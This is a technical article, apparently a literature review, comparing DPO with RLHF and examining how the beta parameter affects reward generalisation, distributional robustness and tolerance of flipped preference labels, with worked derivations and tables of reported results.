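| UltraFeedback (chat) | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Unseen pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
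| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward was much more accurate than the implicit reward when the test answers were similar in meaning to the training answers but worded differently. When the subject changed completely, the implicit reward did as well or better. Razin and colleagues leave explaining this to future work.

They attribute the implicit reward's weakness to its dependence on particular tokens. An explicit reward model instead computes its score from a hidden representation, a list of numbers that the network uses to summarise the whole answer. Training that raises one answer's reward therefore tends to raise the reward of answers with similar representations, which often have similar meanings.

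An answer's implicit reward is a log-probability ratio, so it can rise only if the policy makes that exact sequence of tokens more likely. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, making "Certainly" more likely as the first word of an answer can make "Sure" less likely, even though the two mean the same thing. Training can therefore lower the implicit reward of an answer that closely resembles the preferred one.

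This effect can be strong. In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues trained an explicit and an implicit reward to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four hand-written answers of each type. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still right every time, but the implicit reward preferred the disagreeing answer and was right only about 2% of the time.

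They prove that, in a simplified case where every answer is a single token and the hidden representations stay fixed, the implicit reward's accuracy on tokens absent from the training data stays at 50%, no better than chance. Real training changes the representations, which may be why most accuracies in the table are higher.

### Does the implicit reward have to learn to write?

Razin and colleagues show that a DPO-trained model, which both ranks and writes answers, need not be worse at ranking them because it has difficulty writing them. Swamy and colleagues' explanation for the gap in policies, that writing is harder, therefore doesn't necessarily explain the gap in ranking. The implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed since the start of training. With β = 0.1, raising a correct answer's probability from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁶ gives it a reward of 0.92. That could be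 enough to rank it above the wrong answers, but the policy would still practically never write it.

They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but generally very hard to find. After training on pairs of correct and incorrect routes, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward, but the model with the implicit reward could not produce any correct routes.

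Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing answers may still explain why DPO produces worse policies than RLHF. Their result concerns only how accurately the two rewards rank answers, but it weakens one part of Swamy and colleagues' case, which uses the difficulty of writing to explain why reward models rank familiar data better. Dependence on particular tokens could also explain this better ranking, and could make DPO's policies worse.

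### Changing only the reward model

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found a smaller ranking gap. They used Gemma and Mistral models with 2 or 7 billion parameters and six preference datasets. The implicit and explicit rewards were about equally accurate on unseen pairs from the training dataset. On data from other sources, the explicit reward was more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons. Across five such settings, the implicit reward's accuracy fell by 3% on average and by at most 7%.

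The two studies' results partly conflict. Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points between the explicit and implicit rewards on unseen UltraFeedback pairs, where Lin and colleagues found almost none. Lin and colleagues chose their settings with a sweep on UltraFeedback and trained DPO for two epochs but the reward model for one, which may have helped the implicit reward. They also found the explicit reward was better when the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles, whereas Razin and colleagues found the opposite when the prompts changed from chat to mathematics and code.

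Lin and colleagues then tested whether more accurate ranking leads to a better policy. They ran iterative DPO, in which the policy writes new answers in each round and a reward labels them. One version used an explicit reward model, and the other the implicit reward from the first round of DPO. Both started from the same Gemma-2B model and otherwise used the same procedure, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reward. The figures are length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

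| Reward used for labelling | Before training | After offline DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Implicit | 5.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

Two rounds of new samples added almost 4 points with the explicit reward and about 1 point with the implicit reward. Most of the benefit therefore depended on having a separate reward model, at least for this small model.

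Zhang (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. Using controlled experiments, Zhang identified the explicit preference model as a key reason why iterative DPO does better than offline DPO. Zhang's method, DP3O, is meant to get this benefit without iteration by first fitting a preference model, then training the policy offline on that model's estimated probabilities. A pair with an estimated probability of 0.55 pushes the policy less than one at 0.95, whereas ordinary DPO would label both as wins.

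### Tuning and the 2024 comparisons

None of these studies varies only the amount of tuning. Swamy and colleagues came closest to ruling out tuning as a cause of the difference in results. They gave both methods identical settings and tuned offline DPO extensively. It scored well above the results in earlier work but still did worse than the other method. Lanchantin and colleagues used different settings for different tasks, and report that DPO training often became unstable until they changed a constant in the optimiser.

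Tuning is a bigger concern in the older comparisons. According to Raheja and Pochhi, PPO did better than DPO in the experiments in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), provided it was carefully tuned. The paper gives another example of DPO moving probability to an answer that the reference model never produces, which PPO's KL penalty prevents. The later experiments suggest that PPO itself isn't essential, because DPO gains much of PPO's advantage when it trains on fresh samples with a good reward.

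In 2024, Tang and colleagues rejected several other explanations and concluded that fresh samples were valuable in themselves. Lanchantin and colleagues' results also support their importance. But Lin and colleagues' iterative experiment shows that the gain depends heavily on who labels the samples, and Swamy and colleagues found two tasks on which fresh samples helped little or not at all.

According to Raheja and Pochhi, Ivison and colleagues' *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that better preference data improved results by 8%, while switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5%.

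The starting model can matter even more. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma models on HH-RLHF with DPO and with a method it calls direct reward. The table gives each model's win rate against the original chat model, ignoring ties.

| Starting point | Method | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | DPO | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Original chat model | Direct reward | 72.4% | 68.4% |
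| After supervised fine-tuning | DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Direct reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |

According to the paper, these figures don't rank the methods directly, because the trained models were never compared with each other. Even so, adding a supervised stage before DPO raised Qwen's win rate by 35 points and moved DPO from well behind direct reward to ahead of it. On Gemma, the same stage raised DPO's win rate by only 7 points, and direct reward stayed ahead.

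## Does DPO contain a distributionally robust objective?

Wu and colleagues state that DPO "inherently embeds" the principles of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). They treat β as a measure of how much noise in the reference model DPO can tolerate, and conclude that a smaller β makes training more robust. But in RLHF, a larger β makes the policy less sensitive to reward errors on unfamiliar answers, so both lowering and raising β seem to increase robustness. The explanation depends on what DRO requires and which part of DPO is supposed to provide it.

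### Training against the worst plausible data

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the observed data. DRO minimises the average loss under the worst distribution within a set distance of the observed one:

min over θ, max over Q, of E_Q[loss(θ)], subject to D(Q, P) ≤ η.

P is the observed distribution, Q is any alternative to it, D measures the distance between them, and the radius η is the largest distance allowed. The learner chooses the parameters θ to minimise the loss, while an imaginary adversary chooses Q within that radius to maximise it.

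If D is the KL divergence, the adversary does best by weighting each example in proportion to exp(loss/γ), where γ is a positive number that depends on the radius. Faury, Tanielian and colleagues (2019) derive this in *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization*. Suppose two examples have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, with an average of 0.7. At γ = 1, the adversary gives the harder example 73% of the weight, which raises the average to 0.93. The KL divergence of these weights from equal weights is 0.11 nats. As γ falls towards zero, the weight concentrates on the hardest example, and as γ grows, the result approaches the plain average.

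This pessimism is meant to avoid disappointment. Faury and colleagues study systems that learn from logs of past decisions, such as which advertisement to show. The policy that looks best on the logs usually does worse in use, partly because luck helped it look best. Their paper shows that with a suitable radius and enough data, the worst-case loss of any fixed policy is above its true loss with a chosen probability, such as 95%, whereas the plain average is above it only half the time. The radius needed is small, on the order of 0.004 for 1,000 examples, and it is inversely proportional to the number of examples.

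### What DRO does to the DPO loss

Several methods explicitly put this game around the DPO loss. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) let the adversary choose the joint distribution of prompts, answers and labels. They are concerned that a model's users may have different preferences from the people who labelled its training data. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) lets the adversary change only the mix of prompts.

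Suppose 80% of the recorded choices for a single pair of answers favour the first. DPO's best margin is then log 4, or 1.39, at any β. If such an adversary can lower that share to 60%, a KL divergence of about 0.10, the worst-case loss is smallest at a margin of log 1.5, or 0.41. DRO therefore makes the model less confident in the first answer, in case future users agree less than the labellers did.

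For this pair, raising β would have had the same effect on the policy. The change in log-odds is the margin divided by β, so a margin of 0.41 at β = 1 gives the same policy as a margin of 1.39 at β = 3.4. But no single β reproduces the adversary's effect on every pair. If 99% of choices favour the first answer, the same radius cuts the best margin from 4.60 to 2.41, which is equivalent to raising β to only 1.9. If the split is 60 to 40, the adversary can reverse the majority, and the best margin is zero. Still, insofar as β can stand in for this kind of robustness, a larger β does so.

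The choice of distance also determines which examples the adversary can use. A KL adversary can only reweight examples in the data, while a Wasserstein adversary, whose distance measures how far examples would have to move, can also add examples close to the observed ones. *TPO* (2026) uses a Wasserstein adversary that can change a pair's label, and proves that the best margin then stays finite. For example, if the adversary may move 10% of a pair's weight to the opposite label, the best margin is log 9, or about 2.2, even when every recorded label agrees and ordinary DPO has no finite best margin.

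Xu and colleagues report that standard DPO does worse when the preferences used for evaluation differ from those used for training, and that their robust versions degrade less. They trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on labels from one reward model and evaluated them on other rewards. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, they also prove a bound on the error in the robust policy's parameters that shrinks as n^(−1/4) with n preference pairs, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

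None of this guarantees protection against flipped labels. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, notes that the adversary in robust DPO concentrates on examples with a high DPO loss, and that preference labels can be systematically wrong. A flipped pair will often have a high loss precisely because the policy has learned the correct preference, so the adversary gives it extra weight. (Dr. DPO, the loss that Wu and colleagues propose for flipped labels, gives such pairs less weight.)

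### Where Wu and colleagues find DRO in DPO

Wu and colleagues don't claim that DPO already contains an adversary over preference pairs. They locate the DRO one step earlier, in the objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. They write that objective with a limit on the KL divergence in place of a penalty:

max over π of E_π[r(x, y)], subject to KL(π‖πref) ≤ η.

They call this reward-modelling DRO, and it does resemble the inner half of a DRO problem, with the policy π in place of Q, the reference model in place of the observed data, and the reward in place of the loss. They argue that supervised fine-tuning makes the reference model a close copy of its training data, so any noise in those data is also in the reference model. Searching a ball around the reference model would then be like searching a ball around noisy data.

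Theorem 3.1 solves the constrained problem with Lagrange multipliers. One multiplier, α, keeps the probabilities summing to one. The other is attached to the KL limit, and it turns out to be β. The solution is

r(x, y) = β\*(η) log[π(y|x)/πref(y|x)] − α,

and working out α gives −β log Z(x). So this is the same formula that Rafailov and colleagues obtained by rearranging the best policy. The mathematics is sound, and the theorem does add something, since β is now the price of the KL limit at a given radius instead of a number to tune.

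Lemma 3.2 gives that price as

β\*(η) = √(V/2η),

where V is the variance of the reward over the reference model's answers. A noisier reference model, the argument goes, calls for a larger search, so η should be larger and β smaller. Wu and colleagues describe β as a "noise reflector" for this reason, and their conclusion says that a smaller β "enhances stability against uncertain data".

### How accurate is the formula for β?

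The lemma comes from Faury and colleagues, who state it only as an approximation, whereas Wu and colleagues state it as an equality. The derivation shows when this difference matters.

By duality, the best reward within radius η equals the minimum over β of

βη + β log E_ref[exp(r/β)],

with the average taken over the reference model's answers. When β is large compared with the spread of the rewards, r/β is small, and a second-order expansion gives

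log E_ref[exp(r/β)] ≈ E_ref[r]/β + V/(2β²).

The expression to minimise becomes βη + E_ref[r] + V/(2β). Its derivative with respect to β is η − V/(2β²), which is zero at β = √(V/(2η)).

If a reference model gives two answers equally often and their rewards are 1 and 0, the variance V is 0.25, so the lemma implies a radius of 0.125/β². The exact radius is the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference model, where the best policy gives the better answer with probability σ(1/β).

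| β | Radius according to the lemma | Exact KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.328 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 0.693 |

At β = 0.1, DPO's usual default, the lemma gives a radius of 12.5 nats. No policy over these two answers can be more than log 2, or 0.693 nats, from the reference model, so the radius is too large by a factor of 18 and doesn't exclude any policy.

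A language model has vastly more than two possible answers, so its policy can move much further from the reference model. If rewards follow a normal distribution over the reference model's answers, the second-order expansion is exact and the lemma holds at every β. But at V = 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy would be 50 nats from the reference model, with an average reward ten standard deviations above the reference model's. Real rewards seem unlikely to stay normally distributed that far above the mean.

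The lemma is still right about the direction: lowering β never reduces the KL divergence of the best policy, so a smaller β does go with a larger radius. But one β doesn't correspond to one radius. With β = 1, the pair with rewards of 1 and 0 has a radius of 0.111, while a pair with rewards of 0.1 and 0 has a radius of 0.00125. Giving every prompt the same radius would take a different β for each prompt. The single β in RLHF and DPO corresponds at best to a limit on the average KL divergence over prompts.

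The choice of divergence also matters, because the same β can limit the policy tightly under one divergence and hardly at all under another. On Anthropic's HH dialogues, Wu and colleagues replaced the KL divergence in DPO with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and, separately, with three α-divergences. At β = 0.1, the win rates ranged from 41.2% to 54.4%. After they tuned β for each divergence, the range was 54.6% to 58.5%, and some of the best β values were as low as 10⁻⁶.

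In DPO there is a further problem, because the reward in the lemma is not given in advance. Training fits it together with the policy. The implicit reward is β log(π/πref), so its variance is β² times the variance of the log-ratio. Putting that into the lemma gives

η ≈ ½ Var_ref[log(π/πref)],

and β has disappeared. What is left is a general approximation, true of any policy close to its reference model. For β to determine the radius, something else has to fix the size of the reward differences. Many labels on every pair would do that. With one label per pair, nothing in the loss does.

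### Is there an adversary?

The main difficulty, more than the formula, is that in reward-modelling DRO the learner does the maximising. In standard DRO, an adversary picks Q to hurt the learner. Here the maximising policy is the one the learner will use, and it raises the reward, which the learner wants.

| | DRO | Reward-modelling DRO |
|---|---|---|
| What varies inside the ball | The data distribution | The learner's own policy |
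| Centre of the ball | The observed data | The reference model |
| What the maximum raises | The loss | The reward |
| Result at a radius of zero | Ordinary training | The reference model, unchanged |
| Effect of a larger radius | More caution | More trust in the reward |

In the two-answer example, an adversary restricted to a KL radius of 0.111 around the reference model would choose the distribution that gives the better answer only 27% of the time. Wu and colleagues define the worst-case distribution as the one that "maximizes risk" within the KL limit, which describes this distribution if risk means low reward. But the formula they optimise in reward-modelling DRO produces the distribution that gives the better answer 73% of the time.

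The last row of the table matters most for β. In DRO, a larger radius requires the learner to perform tolerably under more possible distributions, whereas in reward-modelling DRO it lets the learner pursue a high reward further, even if that reward is wrong. Faury and colleagues use DRO to guard against this kind of selection, because the policy with the highest estimated reward tends to be one whose reward is overestimated.

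The analogy has some merit, because in both problems a larger ball is more likely to contain the right distribution. But DRO optimises for the worst case over the whole ball, so it works without identifying the right one. The policy search has to select a single distribution, and it uses the reward to do so.

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues address DPO's lack of an explicit min-max structure. They trace the minimum and maximum to the two stages of RLHF. Reward modelling minimises a loss on the preference pairs, and reinforcement learning then maximises the reward while keeping the policy close to the reference model. Substituting the solution of the second stage into the first gives the DPO loss, so in their view the maximum remains implicit in it. They add that DRO traditionally maximises a loss, but that the criterion varies between applications.

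RLHF contains a minimisation and a maximisation, but they don't form a min-max problem. In DRO, one player minimises the same quantity that the other maximises. In RLHF, the policy isn't trained to increase the reward model's prediction error, and the reward model is trained without accounting for what the policy will do. The substitution that produces DPO therefore removes a cooperative step.

DPO's loss is a plain average over preference pairs. It is 0.7 for two pairs with losses of 0.7 each, and also 0.7 for two pairs with losses of 0.2 and 1.2. A DRO objective with a radius of 0.11 would give 0.7 in the first case and 0.93 in the second.

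DPO's gradient gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly, but this does not make its objective distributionally robust. A pair with a margin of −2 gets 7.4 times the gradient weight of a pair with a margin of +2 because of the slope of the loss on each pair, as in any logistic regression. A KL adversary with γ = 1, which DPO lacks, would multiply that ratio by a further 7.4, to about 55.

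### When the reference model is poor

Wu and colleagues also tested their prediction that a worse reference model calls for a smaller β. They degraded only the supervised stage. For the film reviews, they varied the share of low-quality text in the fine-tuning data and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. For the HH dialogues, they trained Pythia-2.8B and replaced some of the preferred answers in the supervised stage with the rejected answers to the same prompts. They then used GPT-4 to judge how often the final model's answers beat the preferred answers in the dataset.

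On the film reviews at β = 0.1, DPO earned clearly less reward when it started from the degraded reference model. The gap closed once the policies' KL divergence from their reference models exceeded about 10 nats. Each policy's divergence is measured from its own reference model, so policies with the same divergence may differ. When all of the fine-tuning text was low-quality, β = 0.01 did better than β = 0.1. On the dialogues, the best β fell as the share of rejected answers rose.

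The paper's main text at one point describes the noise in the film reviews as low-quality pairs added to the training data, which would also have changed the DPO stage. But an appendix states that the DPO data stayed the same throughout, and the interpretation here depends on that.

So the prediction held on both datasets. But it doesn't take DRO to make it, because the optimum that RLHF and DPO share already implies it:

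policy log-odds = reference log-odds + reward gap/β.

Fine-tuning on rejected answers worsens the reference log-odds on the same pairs that DPO later trains on. If the preference labels are good, the remedy is to lower β, which gives the reward gap more influence. Suppose the reference model gives the better answer 1% of the time and the reward gap is 1. The optimal policy then gives the better answer 2.7% of the time at β = 1 and 99.6% of the time at β = 0.1.

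The experiments therefore support using a smaller β when the reference model is poor and the preference data are good. They can't show whether DPO contains a robust objective, because the closed-form optimum predicts the same result without one. They also can't show that a small β is safe when the reward is unreliable, because the runs used uncorrupted preference pairs.

Hu and colleagues make a different argument, that DPO adapts to noise in the reference model. Up to a constant, the DPO loss on a pair equals log(γ + u), where u is the policy's odds of giving the rejected answer instead of the preferred one, raised to the power β, and γ is the same quantity for the reference model. They read γ as a noise level, since it is large when the reference model favours the rejected answer. A large γ makes the loss nearly a straight line in u, whereas a small γ makes it steep near zero and flat elsewhere.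 Researchers in robust estimation likewise recommend a straighter penalty when noise is high. This is an analogy, and Hu and colleagues apply it only when something such as early stopping restricts the policy, because with one label per pair the unrestricted optimum ignores the reference model. A high γ can also mean that the reference model is right and the label is wrong. The adaptation also fades as β falls, because γ approaches 1, the value it always has for a pair with even odds. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by 148 to 1, γ is 148 at β = 1, 1.65 at β = 0.1 and 1.05 at β = 0.01.

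### An adversary that alters the reward

There is a genuine adversary in the RLHF objective, but it acts on the reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, prove that maximising reward with a KL penalty is the same as maximising reward against an opponent that may alter it within limits. Their β is the inverse of DPO's, so a large β in their paper means weak regularisation. In DPO's notation, and treating a whole answer as one decision, their result is

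max over π of { E_π[r] − β KL(π‖πref) } = max over π, min over Δ, of E_π[r − Δ],

where Δ(y) is the amount that the adversary subtracts from the reward of answer y. The adversary may use any Δ for which

Σ πref(y) exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1.

Under this limit, subtracting reward from one answer uses up part of the adversary's budget, so the adversary must add reward to other answers to compensate.

The proof for a fixed policy is short. For any permitted Δ,

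E_π[Δ]/β − KL(π‖πref) = E_π[ log( πref exp(Δ/β)/π ) ] ≤ log Σ πref exp(Δ/β) ≤ 0.

The first inequality holds because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. So the adversary can't cost the policy more than β KL(π‖πref). It can cost exactly that much by choosing

Δ(y) = β log[π(y)/πref(y)],

which makes the sum equal to one. The KL penalty is thus the damage that the worst permitted alteration would do, and that alteration has the same formula as DPO's implicit reward.

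With the same rewards of 1 and 0 and a uniform reference model, the best policy at β = 1 gives the better answer 73% of the time. The worst alteration lowers the better answer's reward by 0.38 and raises the other's by 0.62, so both end up at 0.62. Brekelmans and colleagues call this indifference, a familiar feature of equilibrium in games. Against the best adversary, the learner gets the same reward whichever answer it gives. At β = 0.1, the worst alteration lowers the better answer's reward by only 0.07 and raises the other's by 0.93, so both end up at 0.93.

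A larger β therefore allows a stronger adversary, and the best policy for that β can withstand larger errors in the reward. The next table gives each policy's expected reward with unaltered rewards, against the adversary allowed at β = 0.1, and against the one allowed at β = 1.

| Policy | Unaltered reward | Against the weaker adversary | Against the stronger adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
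| Best policy for β = 1 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Best policy for β = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.31 |

The policy trained with a small β is the best choice if the reward is nearly right, but it does worse against the stronger adversary than no training would.

The limit on Δ lets the adversary lower an answer's reward by at most −β log πref(y), so it can do more harm to answers that are rarer under the reference model. If an answer has a log-probability of −42 under that model, the adversary can lower its reward by up to 4.2 at β = 0.1 and up to 42 at β = 1. This fits the tendency of reward models to fail on unfamiliar answers, but there's no guarantee that a real reward model's errors stay inside the permitted set at any particular β.

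Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the theory in a small grid world, where an agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. With strong regularisation, the agent's policy withstands large cuts to the reward for moving towards the pill, though the regularised objective is lower. The policy is almost deterministic under weak regularisation and withstands only small cuts. They calculate which reward changes each policy can withstand, but don't test the policies on a reward learned from noisy human judgements.

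They also discuss Eysenbach and Levine (2021), which suggested that stronger regularisation could make policies less robust. That paper studied an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness without using a reference model. An entropy bonus and a KL penalty towards a uniform reference model lead to the same policy, because they differ only by a constant. But the constant changes the limit on the adversary, which becomes Σ exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1. If there are two answers and the adversary leaves the reward unchanged, the sum is 2, so the limit excludes even the original reward. Weighting each term by its reference probability makes the sum 1, and stronger regularisation then always allows the adversary more alterations. The same policy can therefore seem more or less robust depending on how its objective is written.

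### What carries over to DPO

When DPO has enough labels to reach the RLHF optimum, its policy can withstand the same changes to the reward as the RLHF policy. A larger β then does protect against a reward that differs from the fitted one, for instance because users' tastes differ somewhat from the labellers'.

With less data, the fitted reward itself is the problem, and β affects it differently in the two methods. In RLHF, raising β strengthens the adversary without changing the fitted reward. DPO can't hold the reward fixed in this way, because β is part of the reward it fits. When all the labels on a pair agree, DPO's optimum is the same at every β, so a larger β gives no extra protection. β does affect the policy in a finite training run, but the duality doesn't cover that effect.

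For every policy, including an untrained one or one that DPO has ruined, the worst alteration equals the policy's implicit reward under DPO. The match therefore doesn't show that DPO trained the policy to withstand its own worst case. Any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, and subtracting the worst alteration from that reward leaves exactly zero for every answer, at any β. To distinguish a robust policy from a fragile one, we have to compare the policy with a reward that isn't derived from the policy itself.

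DPO also lacks RLHF's protection for answers that nobody compared, because its loss covers only the answers in the dataset. The adversary in RLHF can attack any answer the policy might write.

### Why β seems to work in both directions

A smaller β makes the policy more robust to errors in the reference model, while a larger β makes it more robust to errors in the reward. In the equation for the optimal log-odds, an error in the reference log-odds passes into the policy at full size whatever β is, but a small β makes the reward term so large that the error hardly matters. An error in the reward gap is divided by β, so a large β shrinks it. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives the better of two answers when the true reward gap is 1.

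| Reference model gives the better answer | Fitted reward gap | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 1 (correct) | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 1% of the time | 1 (correct) | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| 50% of the time | −0.5 (wrong) | 38% | 0.7% |

The second row describes the experiments of Wu and colleagues, where the reference model is bad and the preference data are good. The third describes the case Brekelmans and colleagues analyse, where the reference model is more trustworthy than the data. Lowering β because the training data are "noisy" will work well in the second row's situation and badly in the third's.

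If both the reference model and the reward are poor, no value of β fixes both. β only sets their relative influence, and choosing it well requires knowing which is worse. That can be hard to learn from the preference data alone, because when the reference model and the label disagree on a pair, the disagreement doesn't show which is wrong.

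## Can β limit the damage done by wrong labels?

Flipped labels corrupt the preference pairs, so DPO fits a wrong reward even when the reference model is good. The policy depends on the reward gap divided by β, so a larger β seems to help by reducing the effect of errors in that gap. But random flips also shrink the reward gaps whose sign DPO gets right, and a smaller β would partly offset this. Which effect matters more depends on how many labels provide evidence about each preference and how long training lasts.

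### What random flips do to the fitted reward

Suppose a share p of people prefer answer A to answer B, and each recorded label flips with probability ε. A label ends up favouring A in two ways. Either the person chose A and the label stayed as it was, which has probability (1 − ε)p, or the person chose B and the label flipped, which has probability ε(1 − p). The recorded preference for A is therefore

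p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

With plentiful labels, DPO fits the log-odds of the recorded choices, so its implicit reward predicts p̃ instead of p. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves this and concludes that DPO does not tolerate noise. By its formula, the predicted probability is off by 2ε|p − ½|, which rises from zero when people are evenly split to ε when they all agree.

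If 90% of people prefer A and 20% of labels flip, p̃ is 0.74. At every β, the fitted reward gap falls from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. The table shows the effect on the policy.

| β | Change in log-odds with correct labels | Change in log-odds with 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.0 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 2.1 |

The error falls from 11.5 at β = 0.1 to 2.3 at β = 0.5, but the policy loses 52% of its intended change in both cases. A larger β therefore reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

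A flip rate below 50% never reverses the majority. With enough labels, DPO still moves the policy towards A, but not far enough, so the natural correction is a smaller β. For the pair above, training on the flipped data with β = 0.048 would give the same policy as training on correct labels with β = 0.1. But other pairs need different values, such as 0.059 if 60% of people prefer A and 0.029 if 99% do. Any single β therefore moves the policy too far on some pairs and not far enough on others.

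Flipping labels also makes the recorded choices stop following the Bradley–Terry model. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the log-odds of the three choices are 1, 1 and 2 without flips. With 20% of labels flipped, they become 0.57, 0.57 and 0.99. Under Bradley–Terry the third must equal the sum of the first two, which is now 1.14, so no set of rewards fits all three. If the data contain each comparison equally often, DPO fits reward gaps of about 0.52, 0.52 and 1.04. Liang and colleagues state their formula for every pair, but it holds exactly only where DPO can fit each pair's margin independently.

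All of this assumes that flips are random. If labelers make the same mistake on most comparisons of some kind, for instance by choosing the longer summary, the majority label is wrong and more data won't correct it. Liang and colleagues cite estimates of 20% to 40% noise in preference data, but those estimates include ambiguous pairs, so they don't measure the rate of random flips.

### Do flipped pairs pull harder at a larger β?

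DPO's gradient weights each pair by βσ(−margin), so the pairs whose labels the policy contradicts get the most weight. Liang and colleagues call this risky because the label, rather than the policy, may be wrong.

Suppose training has raised the log-odds of the better answer by 10 relative to the reference model. A correctly labelled pair then has a margin of 10β, and a flipped pair has a margin of −10β. The flipped pair's weight is e^(10β) times the correct pair's.

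| β | Weight of a correct pair | Weight of a flipped pair | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.073 | e¹, or 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.497 | e⁵, or 148 |

On these figures, a larger β looks far more vulnerable to flips. But when flips are common, training at β = 0.5 doesn't get as far as a gap of 10. Suppose everyone prefers the same answer and 20% of the labels flip. The correct and flipped labels balance when

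0.8 σ(−margin) = 0.2 σ(margin),

which gives a margin of log 4, or 1.39. That is a gap of 13.9 at β = 0.1 and 2.8 at β = 0.5. At the balance point a flipped pair has four times the weight of a correct one at either β, and there are a quarter as many flipped pairs. Comparing the two values at the same gap compares different stages of training, so the ratio in the table doesn't settle which β is better.

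We can ask the same question about the finished model using an influence function, which measures how fast the optimal parameters start to move when the first few flipped pairs enter a clean dataset. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) derive it for DPO and several variants in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*. It depends on the flipped pairs only through their average gradient, evaluated at the parameters that the clean data would have produced.

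For DPO, that gradient contains the factor σ(−margin). In the worst case, a flipped label rejects an answer to which the clean model gives a very high reward. As that reward grows without limit, the margin on the flipped pair goes to minus infinity and the factor approaches 1, so the pair's influence is bounded but doesn't fall to zero. In robust statistics, a method is called redescending if the influence of a sufficiently extreme outlier falls to zero, and Fujisawa and colleagues prove that DPO isn't redescending.

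β can't supply it. At any positive β the factor approaches 1, and β only determines how soon. At a log-odds gap of 10, a flipped pair already has 73% of the maximum at β = 0.1 and 99% at β = 0.5.

This again makes a larger β look worse, but an influence function also depends on the curvature of the loss, which determines how far a given gradient moves the optimum. For a single pair with many labels, the gradient is proportional to β and the curvature to β², so the effect on the policy's log-odds is proportional to 1/β. When 90% of people prefer A, flipping the first 1% of labels lowers the fitted reward gap by about 0.09. The policy's log-odds fall by about 0.9 at β = 0.1 and about 0.18 at β = 0.5, which in both cases is 4% of the total change that DPO makes at that β.

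The theory assumes that the loss has a proper minimum with positive curvature in every direction. When a dataset has only one label per pair, the loss often has no such minimum. Fujisawa and colleagues used β = 0.1 in all their main experiments, so they didn't test the effect of β.

### One label per pair

When each pair has only one label, flips not only shrink the reward gaps but also make the label more likely to favour the response that fewer people prefer. If 90% of people prefer A and 20% of labels flip, the label favours B 26% of the time, compared with 10% without flips. With three labels per pair, the majority would favour B 17% of the time, compared with 3% without flips.

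When a pair is labelled only once, no other label contradicts the recorded winner, so DPO's optimum always gives that winner, whatever β is. If the pairs shared no parameters, a fully trained policy would give the worse answer on 26% of them, whether β was 0.1 or 0.5.

With less training, β does make a difference. The next table shows how often the policy gives the better answer, averaged over pairs, 26% of them mislabelled. It uses the earlier calculation for one-sided labels, where t is the learning rate times the number of steps.

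| Training time t | β | Reference model right 50% of the time | Reference model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 56% | 91% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 68% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 or 0.5 | 74% | 74% |

If the reference model only guesses, moving away from it helps despite the errors, because 74% of the labels are right. The β that moves the policy faster does better. Early in training, that is the larger β. If the reference model is right 90% of the time, a little training helps slightly, but a lot does serious harm. In this case, the smaller β does better at t = 10 because it has moved the policy less.

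β therefore limits the damage from wrong labels only by limiting what the policy learns from the correct ones too. Holding back is worth it when the reference model is more reliable than the labels. Stopping earlier has the same effect, and in this calculation it matters more than β, since both values end at 74%. As before, an optimiser such as Adam would remove most of the early difference between them.

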